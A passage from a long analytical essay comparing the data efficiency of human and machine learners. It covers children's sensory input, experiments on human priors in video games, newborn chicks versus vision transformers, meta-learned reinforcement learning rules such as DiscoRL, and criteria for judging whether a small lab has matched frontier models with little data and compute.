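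However, the number of bits a learner receives is a poor measure of what it can learn from them. Many children spend their first year in one or two buildings, and three people account for most of the faces they see. *Incorporating simulated spatial context information improves the effectiveness of contrastive learning models* makes this point and estimates that a child makes about 90 million visual fixations by the age of two, compared with hundreds of millions or billions of images in the largest datasets. That estimate assumes 1.4 fixations a second and no sleep, so half as many is more likely.

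### What blind and deafblind people show

Byrnes thinks the abundance of sensory data explains little about human intelligence. He recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that vision and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. Yet he says people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as everyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He also says that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the images in a frontier model's training data.

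Applying Byrnes's percentages to Knoche's total gives a blind child at most 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age twelve, about a seventh of the information in the text corpus, and a deafblind child at most a thirteenth. Knoche himself guesses that the other senses together might supply as many bits as vision, in which case a blind child still receives far more bits than the corpus contains. The strength of the objection depends on which estimate is closer to the truth.

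Even on Knoche's figure, removing half the bits causes no loss of general intelligence. Touch and speech may well already carry the structure that matters (objects, causes, other people), with vision mostly repeating it. But that would mean a small stream of data is enough, and it would leave open why.

### Whether replay counts as data

A learner can also replay old experience or generate new experience inside a model of the world. Byrnes supposes that AlphaZero needed an outside simulator for only 100 of its 40 million games against itself, to learn the rules, and could have simulated the rest internally. He would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about AlphaZero.

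His claim that human replay crowds out fresh experience is partly consistent with the time available to a child. Twelve years is about 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds, of which a child sleeps 1.8 × 10⁸, so replaying experience in real time through every night would not quite double it. To match the ratio in Byrnes's example, 400,000 imagined games for each real one, replay would have to run about 400,000 times faster than real time, or in many parallel streams. One commenter asked whether unconscious simulation might run orders of magnitude faster than real interaction. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible, but gave no reasons in that exchange.

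The simplest solution is to report two numbers, the data a learner took from the world and the total experience it processed. In Byrnes's example, AlphaZero's numbers would be 100 and 40 million. The first matters to a developer who is short of data, while the second drives compute and is therefore the one relevant to the capacity account.

### Taking away what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's existing knowledge helps them play a video game. They built a browser game in which a small figure must climb platforms and ladders, avoid spikes and a pink enemy, pick up a key and reach a door. They then redrew the game to hide particular cues, leaving the layout, rules and shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version once without being told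 the goal.

| Version | What players faced | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Recognisable objects | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Odd ladders | Normal-looking ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain coloured blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Usable surfaces hidden | Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
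| Meaning reversed | Dangers drawn as coins and ice cream, the key and door as spikes and enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Similarity hidden | Usable surfaces hidden, and every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden | Decoy blocks covering every platform, so that nothing stands out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All object cues hidden | Meaning, objects, usable surfaces and similarity hidden together | 20 | 40 |

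Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. The cues mattered because they guided the players' routes. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did when the objects' meaning was hidden. With all the object cues hidden, exploration became almost random, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty, since the most frustrated players left and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes.

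Hiding cues might have made the pictures harder to process. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven program on a smaller version of the game, because the full one was too hard for the programs of the time. Hiding meaning, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the interactions it needed. Dubey and colleagues suggest this is because the program used a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in an image and so has a built-in prior that things that look alike are alike.

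The experiment explains part of the gap between people and programs. In a simple preliminary game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, some 1,300 times as many. Disguising that game raised the human figure to 6,500, which reduced the ratio to about 600. In the main game, hiding every object cue slowed people elevenfold, to about twenty minutes. At the preliminary game's rate of 3,000 presses a minute, that is 60,000 presses, far fewer than the program's 4 million on the easier preliminary game. The rest of the gap may come from a better learning algorithm, or from priors that the experiment left intact. Players still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to finish the game themselves, despite having played earlier versions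 hundreds of times.

The experiment also doesn't show where the priors came from. Dubey and colleagues note that infants treat objects as connected wholes by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The cues that mattered most in the game are the ones that infants use earliest. This fits the evolved-prior account, but even a two-month-old has had two months of experience to learn from. Similarly, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* reports category structure in the visual cortex at an age when either inheritance or experience could have produced it.

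### Giving both learners the same input

Experimenters can control what an animal experiences from its first moment of sight. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used earlier data on chicks that hatched in darkness and grew up alone in chambers with screens for walls. For a week each chick saw a single object rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week the experimenters showed that object on one screen, often from a new angle, and an unfamiliar one on the other. They counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with its own object, and the chicks did well from all 11 new viewpoints.

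Pandey and colleagues then rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, sent a virtual agent around them, and recorded 80,000 images for each of four rearing conditions. They used the images to train vision transformers, which have no built-in assumptions about space, to give similar representations to views less than 300 milliseconds apart. Transformers with three or more layers matched or beat the chicks, and one with a single layer did worse. A convolutional network did 7.3% better than the main transformer, which gives a rough idea of how much a spatial prior helps on this task.

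The comparison was not fully equal. To get answers from the networks, the experimenters trained a final layer on labelled images, which in the main condition came from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges. The chicks got no labels and had seen only one range. But the transformers did about as well as the chicks when the final layer was trained on only one range, and a version without labels scored above chance.

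The comparison also depends on whether repeated images count. At ten images a second, the networks' 80,000 images would take just over two hours to see, while the chicks had a week. But the networks went through their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn visual system learns from about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in a week. The networks therefore needed far fewer distinct images than a chick but processed more than twice as many in total. Neither count gives a gap anywhere near five orders of magnitude.

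The chick also arrives with inherited structure, and some of it may come from training before birth. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. The networks began without the organisation of a newborn's visual system. After training, their early layers responded to edges and their later layers to shapes, and units in later layers responded to larger parts of the image. This shows that a general learner can acquire this organisation from retinal waves, though not that brains do so. The waves contain no information about the particular world outside, so anything the animal learns from them has to come from the inherited machinery that generates them. A careful comparison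 would therefore count the waves as part of the chick's prior as well as part of its data.

Animals also choose what to look at, unlike networks that receive images in a fixed order. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* compared models trained on what 38 toddlers looked at with models trained on views from the same settings with random or no eye movements. The models trained on the toddlers' gaze recognized objects better. Two learners in the same room can therefore receive different data, and one that picks useful data will look more sample-efficient even if its learning algorithm is no better.

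### Training on one child's words

Humans and machines are harder to compare on equal terms in language. Feng and colleagues used first-person recordings of children aged 6 to 36 months from 20 English-speaking families, and trained separate models on each family's transcripts, which ranged from 1,170 to 725,600 tokens. They also trained models on all the families' transcripts together, 2.84 million tokens in total. The table gives the scores for GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. Guessing would score 50% on every test except word similarity, which is scored by correlation with human judgements.

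| Training text | Grammar | Word similarity | Inheriting properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models learned some grammar but nothing measurable about the world. Most three-year-olds know a good deal about the world, but they have had far more input. At three million words a year, the largest transcript is about three months of what a child hears, and the average one is less than three weeks. The models also couldn't see or touch anything and had nobody to talk to. All these differences favour the child, so the scores don't show that a transformer would learn less than a child from the same experience.

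The scores are also noisy. A different model scored 61.8% on grammar when trained on data from a family with only 3,457 tokens, and 59.1% when trained on the family with 725,600. Feng and colleagues found that the probability their models gave to a word correlated with the age at which children learn it, but never predicted that age better than word frequency did.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults invented by GPT-4. Scores on all four tests rose steadily with the amount of text, in most cases along a different curve from the one for real transcripts. They suggest that the invented conversations may be richer and more varied. But, as with Qin and colleagues' paraphrases, the word count leaves out what the writing model already knew.

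### Learning something new after pretraining

Sceptics can accept that trillions of training tokens may only make up for a model's lack of evolution and childhood, and still object that pretrained models learn badly. They argue that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. This comparison is better than most because both learners already have a general education, but the hundred professors are a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

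Knoche gives counterexamples in which a machine learns from little data. A leading language model will often pick up an invented notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow a codebase's local conventions within a session. It does this without changing its weights, because the text in its prompt affects how it processes what follows. He compares this to a child who hears "zebra" once while looking at a striped, horse-like animal and learns the word because she can already pick out animals. On this view, both machines and people need little extra data to learn a new skill if their prior is good enough.

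These cases answer the objection for anything that fits in a prompt. They don't answer it for skills that take a person months to learn, such as predicting which change will break a large codebase, because a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. Impressive results from a few examples also don't always show efficient learning. One commenter on Knoche's post observes that even benchmarks of abstract puzzles draw on human priors, so a model can improve by acquiring those priors instead of learning faster.

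A fair test would use a programming language invented after the model's training ended. The model and a group of experienced programmers would study the same manual and exercises, first for an hour, then for a week, then for several months. After each period, both would solve new problems from memory, so the model's prompt could not include the manual or its earlier work. The experimenters would record how many examples the model used and how much compute it needed to retain what it learned.

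A model that kept up for the whole period would remove the sceptics' best remaining argument. One that kept up for an hour but fell behind over months would show a weakness in turning experience into lasting skill, which Byrnes and Knoche both already expect. They disagree about how much computation it will take to overcome that weakness. Once a system overcomes it, the compute used per lasting lesson will therefore be better evidence of who is right than the number of examples needed.

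## Measuring how much a useful prior costs to find

The costly-prior account claims that good starting assumptions take an enormous search to find. Researchers can test small versions of that claim without waiting for anyone to discover a new algorithm.

The experiment reproduces Roodman's two levels of training on a small scale. An outer search adjusts something the learner starts with, such as its initial connections or the rule that changes them. Inner learners practise a set of tasks with the current candidate, and their scores determine what the search tries next. The experimenters then freeze the result and give it to new learners, which practise tasks that were not used in the search. A second group practises the same tasks from an ordinary starting point. The data saved is the difference in how much experience the two groups need to reach the same score.

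Testing on unfamiliar tasks matters because a search can store answers to the tasks it was tuned on. A starting point tuned on fifty video games might contain facts about those games, so it would need less data to learn them even if it contained no general knowledge. The record of computation also has to include every inner run, even those for discarded candidates.

One such experiment gives a single point on a curve of data saved against search compute. Repeating it with ten and then a hundred times as much search would trace more of the curve, and the three accounts imply different shapes. If the costly-prior account is right, the savings should keep growing over many orders of magnitude of search, and small searches should help little on unfamiliar tasks. If the compact-algorithm account is right, the curve should rise steeply once the search finds the right rule and then flatten, and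 the rule should be short and work on tasks unlike those in the search. If the capacity account is right, most of the saving should vanish when the ordinary learners get the same amount of extra computation to use on their data.

### When a search pays for itself

Suppose that training one learner costs c without the prior and c − s with it, and that finding the prior cost S. After n learners, the total is nc without the search and S + n(c − s) with it. The two are equal when

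n = S/s

If a search takes 10²⁴ FLOP and each learner uses 10²² FLOP, a prior that saves 40% of each learner's compute has s = 4 × 10²¹, so it takes 250 learners to save as much compute as the search used. Even a prior that removed all of each learner's compute would need 100 learners, since s can't exceed c. A company that trains two or three large models a year would spend more compute on this search than it saved, but a species with billions of members would recover the compute within a generation.

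This calculation values data only by the compute needed to process it. A developer who has run out of text might sensibly run a search that uses more compute than it saves. Animals are in a similar position, because they cannot extend their lives to collect more experience.

### A warm-up on cellular automata

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a prior that is very easy to produce. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. They used a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network with random weights as the update rule. Every training sequence came from a new random network, so a language model could predict the next grid only by working out the hidden rule from the earlier grids. To exclude dull patterns, the researchers kept only sequences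 that the gzip file compressor could not shrink to half their size.

They trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these grids, and then on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. The warm-up lowered the final perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by about 4 to 6% in the main comparisons. Models that started from scratch needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same perplexity, even when the warm-up tokens were counted in the other models' totals.

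A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text used ten times as much data and more compute, but the automata still gave 5% lower perplexity and 1.4 times faster training. This result is hard to explain with the capacity account, because the gain came from what the models practised on, not from extra calculation.

The benefit lay mostly in the attention layers, the parts of a model that look back at earlier tokens. Lee and colleagues found that resetting those layers after the warm-up removed more of the gain than resetting any other part. The warmed-up models also had 22 times as many components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. This skill developed as the models inferred one hidden rule after another, without anyone searching for it in particular. A hand-written formula for the starting weights barely helped. In a 400-million-parameter model,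 it cut perplexity from 17.83 to only 17.81, while the warm-up cut it to 16.32.

An ordinary processor can generate all the automaton data within minutes. The search lay instead in the researchers' work on which grids to use and how to train on them. All their experiments took more than 20,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, which gives a rough value for S. Counting the baselines and final runs inflates this estimate, while leaving out earlier failed projects lowers it.

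The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 98 billion tokens. A warmed-up model that learns 1.6 times as fast needs about 61 billion tokens to match it, which saves 37 billion. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so this saves 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 460 chip-hours if an H200 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, under half its peak speed. About 44 such runs would therefore save as much compute as was used to find the prior. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, a single run would save 46,000 chip-hours, more than that total, provided that the warm-up still gave the same proportional gain.

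It is unclear whether the improvement would hold at larger scales. On one collection of web text, the improvement in perplexity grew from 4% to 6% between models of 1.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. On another, it fell from 8.6% for the best 400-million-parameter model to 5.8% at 3 billion. Lee and colleagues say they have not tested it on the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

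The warm-up shows that at least one useful prior is easy to find, which counts against the strongest form of the costly-prior account. But it saves only a factor of 1.6. Closing the 100,000-fold gap between children and language models would take about 25 independent savings of that size, and there is no reason to expect the other 24 to be as easy to find.

### Learning rules that a search discovered

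Researchers can also search for the learning rule itself. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's most successful attempt, a reinforcement learning rule called DiscoRL. Experts ordinarily write such rules as equations, but DiscoRL uses a neural network instead. The network takes in a game-playing agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent to adjust toward. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can invent new things for agents to predict.

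The rule network starts with random weights, so at first agents trained with it learn nothing useful. DeepMind ran a large population of agents, each in its own game, and calculated how a small change to the shared rule would alter their performance. Repeating this many times turned the random rule into an effective one.

The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games. The researchers then used it unchanged to train new agents in two collections of environments outside that search, ProcGen and DMLab-30. A second version, Disco103, came from a search that also included those collections. The researchers tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had used. DiscoRL beat or roughly matched the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks, and it also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those in the search. It performed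 better as the searches covered more environments, and more varied and complex ones.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips for 60 hours. Each core has a peak speed of roughly 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the search used at most about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half of Byrnes's estimate for one human upbringing. Gaspard also reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps of play per game, a total of 34 billion steps. The Atari evaluation gave each new agent 200 million steps, so if both figures count steps in the same way, the search for Disco57 used as much experience as 171 ordinary agents. A rule that halved the experience each agent needed would save that much after 342 agents. However, the published results mostly compare scores, so this calculation still lacks a measured saving per agent.

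The costly-prior account predicts the improvement with more environments, since each addition to the search led to a better rule. The compact-algorithm account can also explain it if the search was still approaching a simple rule. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep enlarging the search until performance levelled off, then check whether a few lines of mathematics could replace the network.

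Gaspard, working alone, tried a much smaller search. He ran DeepMind's procedure on sixteen artificial games, whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. The search used 225 million steps, about 150 times fewer than the search for Disco57, and took 616 GPU-hours. He then trained fresh agents with the finished rule and compared them with agents that used DQN, a standard method that DeepMind researchers designed by hand in the 2010s. On four artificial games that he had kept out of the search, the new rule scored 96% of the way from random play to DQN. It did much worse on six games that people had designed. The table gives average scores after 4 million steps; higher is better.

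| Game | Rule before the search | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Gaspard's rule closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN. So a small search did find something general, but using it would not save enough to justify the search. DQN is freely available and does better, so s is negative in the break-even formula. This is a single run by one researcher, and the results varied a lot between agents, so it is weak evidence of what a larger search on artificial games would find.

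Disco103 also trailed DQN on four of the six games. The comparison put it at a disadvantage, because DeepMind developed the rule with large agents that took images as input and trained for 20 to 200 million steps, while Gaspard used small agents that took a list of numbers and trained for 4 million. Still, a prior that needs conditions like those of its own search is less general than one that doesn't. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines transfer to another kind of environment by comparing Disco103 with hand-designed methods in cooperative tasks. In these tasks, each agent's learning changes its partner's environment, which never happened during the search.

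Searches that used little compute have produced rules that partly generalize. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) searched only on toy environments and found a rule that reached "non-trivial performance" on Atari games. Nobody knows the least compute needed to find a rule of a given quality, because researchers have rarely compared search methods. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie et al. (2025) describe a "severe lack of comparison" in the field.

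### A small network that wires a larger one

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so any inherited wiring has to come from a compact recipe. In a simple model of this, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, trained a small "genome" network, with three layers of 16 units, to generate connections inside a larger network. The genome network takes the positions of two neurons and their module number, and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

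The larger network had to solve two memory tasks. In one, it read a stream of zeros and ones and reported whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In the other, it reported whether the latest digit matched an earlier one. The researchers made the tasks harder by asking about longer stretches of digits, and added a module of 20 to 80 neurons at each stage. Linking two modules of 80 neurons takes 6,400 connections, so the number of adjustable values grows quickly if each connection is learned separately. With the genome network, that number hardly grew as the tasks got longer. The generated connections were also very regular, and in smaller modules they withstood random damage better.

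This result concerns the length of a prior and doesn't show how hard the prior is to find. Hamidi and colleagues define learning efficiency as the difficulty of the task solved per trainable parameter, which is different from sample efficiency. They did not measure whether the generated wiring reduced the number of examples needed, or try it on a new task. Both would be easy to test by freezing the genome network after one task, letting it wire a fresh network for the other, and counting how many examples that network needs compared with a randomly wired one.

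### Writing the prior by hand

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) wrote a prior by hand instead of searching for one, in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game consists of objects of various kinds, that objects of each kind follow regular rules when they touch others, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It tracks which sets of rules fit its observations, seeks out contacts between objects whose effects it hasn't yet learned, and plans by simulating the game under the most probable rules.

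Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games, with twenty people on each game. Plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so that nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance. EMPA's learning efficiency, which combines the share of levels completed with the speed of completing them, was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and better than people's on about two thirds of them. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Tsividis and colleagues don't regard DQN as a serious model of human learning, and use it only to show how much a good prior might be worth.

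EMPA learns quickly because its assumptions leave little to find out. With ten kinds of object, its language can describe about 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, so about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. The program also receives a list of the objects and their positions, so it never has to learn to see. Its language for describing games is a subset of the one programmers used to write them, which guarantees a good match between prior and task. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work as well in environments that match less closely. Later work on the same approach, *Synthesizing World Models For Bilevel Planning*, describes the existing systems' languages as restrictive and their planning methods as hard to scale.

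When a reader of Knoche's post cited this experiment as support, someone replied that the post was about the sample efficiency of deep learning, and EMPA isn't a deep learning system. The reader conceded the point but thought the result still supported Knoche's more general claim that priors matter. Both are right. EMPA can't show that a neural network would learn as fast with the same assumptions, but it does show that the right assumptions can reduce the data needed by a factor of 100 or more.

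The work of Tsividis and colleagues doesn't measure how much search it took to find the priors they used. They could write these priors down because they already had them in their own heads, from evolution and childhood, and one research group could do the copying. If most of the human prior can be copied this way, the size of the original search hardly matters to engineers. However, the parts that people can describe in words may be the easy ones, and Tsividis and colleagues leave open where human priors come from.

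### Why evolution's bill is a loose upper bound

Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the neural computation in evolution is almost 4 × 10¹⁸ times the compute DeepMind used to find DiscoRL. The two searches produced very different things, since DiscoRL is one component of an agent that plays games. But designers have several reasons to expect to need much less compute than evolution used, even for something like a human brain.

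Most of the 10⁴¹ FLOP did not go into testing brain designs. Cotra's figure includes all the activity of a worm's neurons throughout its life, whether or not the worm carries a mutation that affects learning. An engineer can also select for fast learning directly, whereas evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so a fast learner with a weak immune system could die without passing on its advantage.

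Unlike natural selection, engineers can also search with gradients, as the work on DiscoRL and the genome network did. Hamidi and colleagues propose replacing gradients with simulated evolution in future work. If they ran both methods on the same tasks and recorded the compute for each, the ratio would directly measure, though on a small scale, how much less compute engineers need when they use gradients.

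Spreading the bill over everyone who has benefited makes it look no more like a market price. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so each one's share is 10³⁰ FLOP, about a million times the 10²⁴ that Carlsmith's median implies for thirty years of brain activity. Evolution's search would break even in compute only if a person without the inherited prior needed a million lifetimes of thinking to catch up. (Other species share the inheritance, but most of them have much smaller brains.)

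None of this puts a useful ceiling on the designers' bill. It could be 10²⁵ FLOP or 10³⁵, before counting any simulated environment.

### Why small experiments may mislead

The compute an outer search needs depends on how long each inner learner must train before its score is informative. In Gaspard's results, agents that used his rule had learned almost nothing after 500,000 steps on Acrobot, a game in which the player must swing a jointed arm up to a target. They averaged −499, about the same as with the untrained rule. By 4 million steps, four of the five agents could reach the target. A search that judged rules on the shorter test would have rejected this one.

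For human-like learning, the trials might have to be very long. If testing one design meant raising a simulated person to adulthood, at Byrnes's figure of 6 × 10²² FLOP, a search through a million designs would take 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 24,000 times the compute used to train PaLM. If a few simulated weeks of infancy were enough to rank the designs, the same search would need only a few thousandths as much. We can't learn which is closer to the truth from experiments on video games or number sequences. Researchers could start to find out by ranking the same learning rules after short, medium and long lives, and checking how often the rule that ranks first early on also ranks first at the end.

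Small tasks may also exaggerate the value of a prior. A short list of assumptions suits games with a handful of object types, and the larger world may require many more, each found by its own search. But a prior that saves little data on a game lasting minutes could save a great deal over years of learning, as Lee and colleagues' growing advantage over longer training runs suggests. So the size of the saving on toy tasks doesn't establish how much search it would take to match evolution's prior. It would be more informative to measure how the data saved and the search compute change as the tasks grow from simple games toward the range of things a child learns.

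## First signal: a small laboratory matches frontier models with little data and compute

If a small laboratory used little data and compute to train a general model as capable as the largest ones, experiments on toy tasks would matter much less. Such a result is fairly likely in the long run if the compact-algorithm account is right, and unlikely if the costly-prior or capacity account is right, so a genuine case would be strong evidence for a compact algorithm. But a laboratory can also appear to match the largest models by borrowing from a larger model or by leaving most of its compute out of the announcement, and neither would be surprising whichever account is right.

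### What would count as a match

Frontier models improve every few months, so judges should name the tests and the model to match before any results come out. The tests also have to allow for facts missing from a small training set. A model trained on two billion words couldn't give the population of every town mentioned in a corpus of trillions, however well it learned. A fair test would either supply the facts needed for each question or teach both models something new, such as an invented programming language.

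The limits on data and compute can come from the disputants' own numbers. According to the pitch reproduced in startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*, a directory entry for a laboratory in this field, people see at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood, so five billion would be a generous limit. Byrnes puts the compute for one human upbringing at 6 × 10²² FLOP. Knoche expects training to need at least 1,000 times the compute of the best consumer GPU, and 1,000 RTX 4090s running for a year would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 10²³ FLOP on the final training run lies between the two, so success within it would fit Byrnes's view and count heavily against Knoche's.

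The result should also meet six conditions. Without them, a rival account can explain the success.

| Condition | What could happen without it | Account that could then explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts from random weights | The model inherits what a much larger training run learned | Costly-prior |
| The laboratory discloses all data and compute, including failed runs and tuning | A long search, or heavy computation on each example, stays hidden | Costly-prior if the hidden compute went on search, capacity if it went on training |
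| No larger model supplies text, answers or grades | The larger model's data reaches the small one indirectly | Costly-prior |
| The model does well on many unrelated tasks | Designers build in assumptions that suit one kind of task | Costly-prior |
| The laboratory publishes results at several scales | An advantage that disappears as models grow looks permanent | Capacity |
| An outside group repeats the result | A mistake, a lucky run or leaked test answers produces the score | Any, since there may be nothing to explain |

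Starting a model from random weights rules out only prior knowledge stored in the weights. Designers also put assumptions into the architecture, the rewards and the way they present the data, so they should list those too.

The laboratory needs to disclose how much compute it used for the final run and, separately, for everything that led to it. If it uses 10²² FLOP for its final run but first tries 1,000 designs at the same scale, its total is about 10²⁵ FLOP, four times what Google used to train PaLM. The result would still show that someone starting from the science published at the time could find the design with 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor, and that anyone who copied it would need only the 10²² FLOP for the final run.

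Contests don't always require entrants to report these totals. BabyLM's standard tracks limit entrants to 10 or 100 million words and ten passes through them, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that they don't limit FLOP. Reported totals can also omit data and compute used in reinforcement learning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, in which developers use a lot of compute to generate attempts, keep those that pass an automatic check, and train on them. A laboratory could report a small set of problems and leave out millions of generated attempts.

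A project with a tiny budget can still keep good records. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a language model of 135 million parameters trained on a single Nvidia L20 GPU. The release includes 1,903 measurements of training error from the main run, counts from the data filters, and a list of known gaps, including the lack of repeat runs with different random seeds. This meets much of the disclosure condition, but the model reaches only part of the performance of other modern models of its size, so it does not come near matching frontier models.

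Automated research makes the compute spent on search harder to count. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), an automated system named Qiushi Engine developed the training methods for an entry in the 2026 BabyLM contest. The entry learned from a very small corpus, but Qiushi Engine presumably relied on language models trained on vastly more text. A laboratory that uses such agents should count their compute as part of its search and accept that the design may contain some of what the agents had learned.

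Copying from larger models can be just as indirect. A larger model may write part of the training text, choose which documents to keep, or grade the answers. Web pages collected since late 2022 include text written by chatbots, so an older corpus is safest. Distillation inside a laboratory is acceptable if the laboratory counts the teacher's compute. For example, *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports that the official solution to NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest in data-efficient training, distils an ensemble into one model. The total should therefore include the compute for the whole ensemble.

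Results at several scales can show whether a new learner's data advantage stays constant or grows, but a single result can't. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the error due to limited data is B/D^β, with β about 0.28. Cutting that error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.28), or about 3,700, times as much data. A new learner with the same β and a smaller B might need a tenth of the data at every level of skill. If it instead had a β of 0.4, a tenfold cut would take only about 320 times as much data, so its advantage would grow about twelvefold with each further tenfold cut.

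A match that fails a condition is still evidence, but weaker. In the earlier illustration, a valid match raised the probability of the compact-algorithm account from 20% to 71%. Suppose instead that the laboratory won't say whether it used a larger model's output. An apparent match is then easier to produce whichever account is true, and its probability might be 0.6 if the compact-algorithm account is true and 0.3 if it is false. The Bayes factor falls from 10 to 2, and the account's probability rises only to 33%.

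### The laboratories that are trying

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, is the best-funded laboratory whose main stated goal is data efficiency. The brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it in late 2025 with Aidan Smith, formerly of the brain-implant company Neuralink. TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with two of the founders, says the company was two months old and had 11 people when it announced the $180 million round in January. On 21 October, Bloomberg reported that it had raised another $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it still had no product.

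The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* gives the company's estimate that today's models need between 100,000 and a million times as much data as people do. The company has not claimed to have closed any of this gap. The lower end of the estimate agrees with the ratio of 115,000 to 300,000 between leading training corpora and the words a child hears by age twelve. But if an adult has seen three billion tokens, a figure consistent with the company's own pitch, the gap is only about 5,000 to 13,000 times. In the January interview, Smith said that models are thousands of times less efficient than people at learning new tasks. A thousandfold improvement would leave a gap of between a factor of five and a factor of a thousand, depending on which of the company's figures is used.

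The funding is not evidence that the approach works. An investor who thought success would be worth $1 trillion could justify a $6 billion valuation even if they gave success only a 0.6% chance. GV, Alphabet's venture fund, wrote in *Better Wings* that firms that backed the established laboratories are also backing this one, so their investment doesn't show that they prefer its approach. The valuation would be some evidence if investors had seen strong unpublished results, but nobody has said that they did.

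The October round also makes it hard to call the company a small-compute laboratory. Most of the January money was to go on compute, according to TBPN Digest, even though Cahn, in *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, justified Sequoia Capital's investment by arguing that data is now the bottleneck and compute is not. GV gave a similar reason for investing, that the next leap won't come from a bigger cluster. If the company spent half of the new $1 billion renting Nvidia H200 chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it would get 250 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is more than 140 times what Google used to train PaLM, and 6,000 times the compute in a human upbringing on Byrnes's estimate. If a company with that budget matched the frontier, the result would be little evidence about how much compute is needed until the company disclosed how much it had used.

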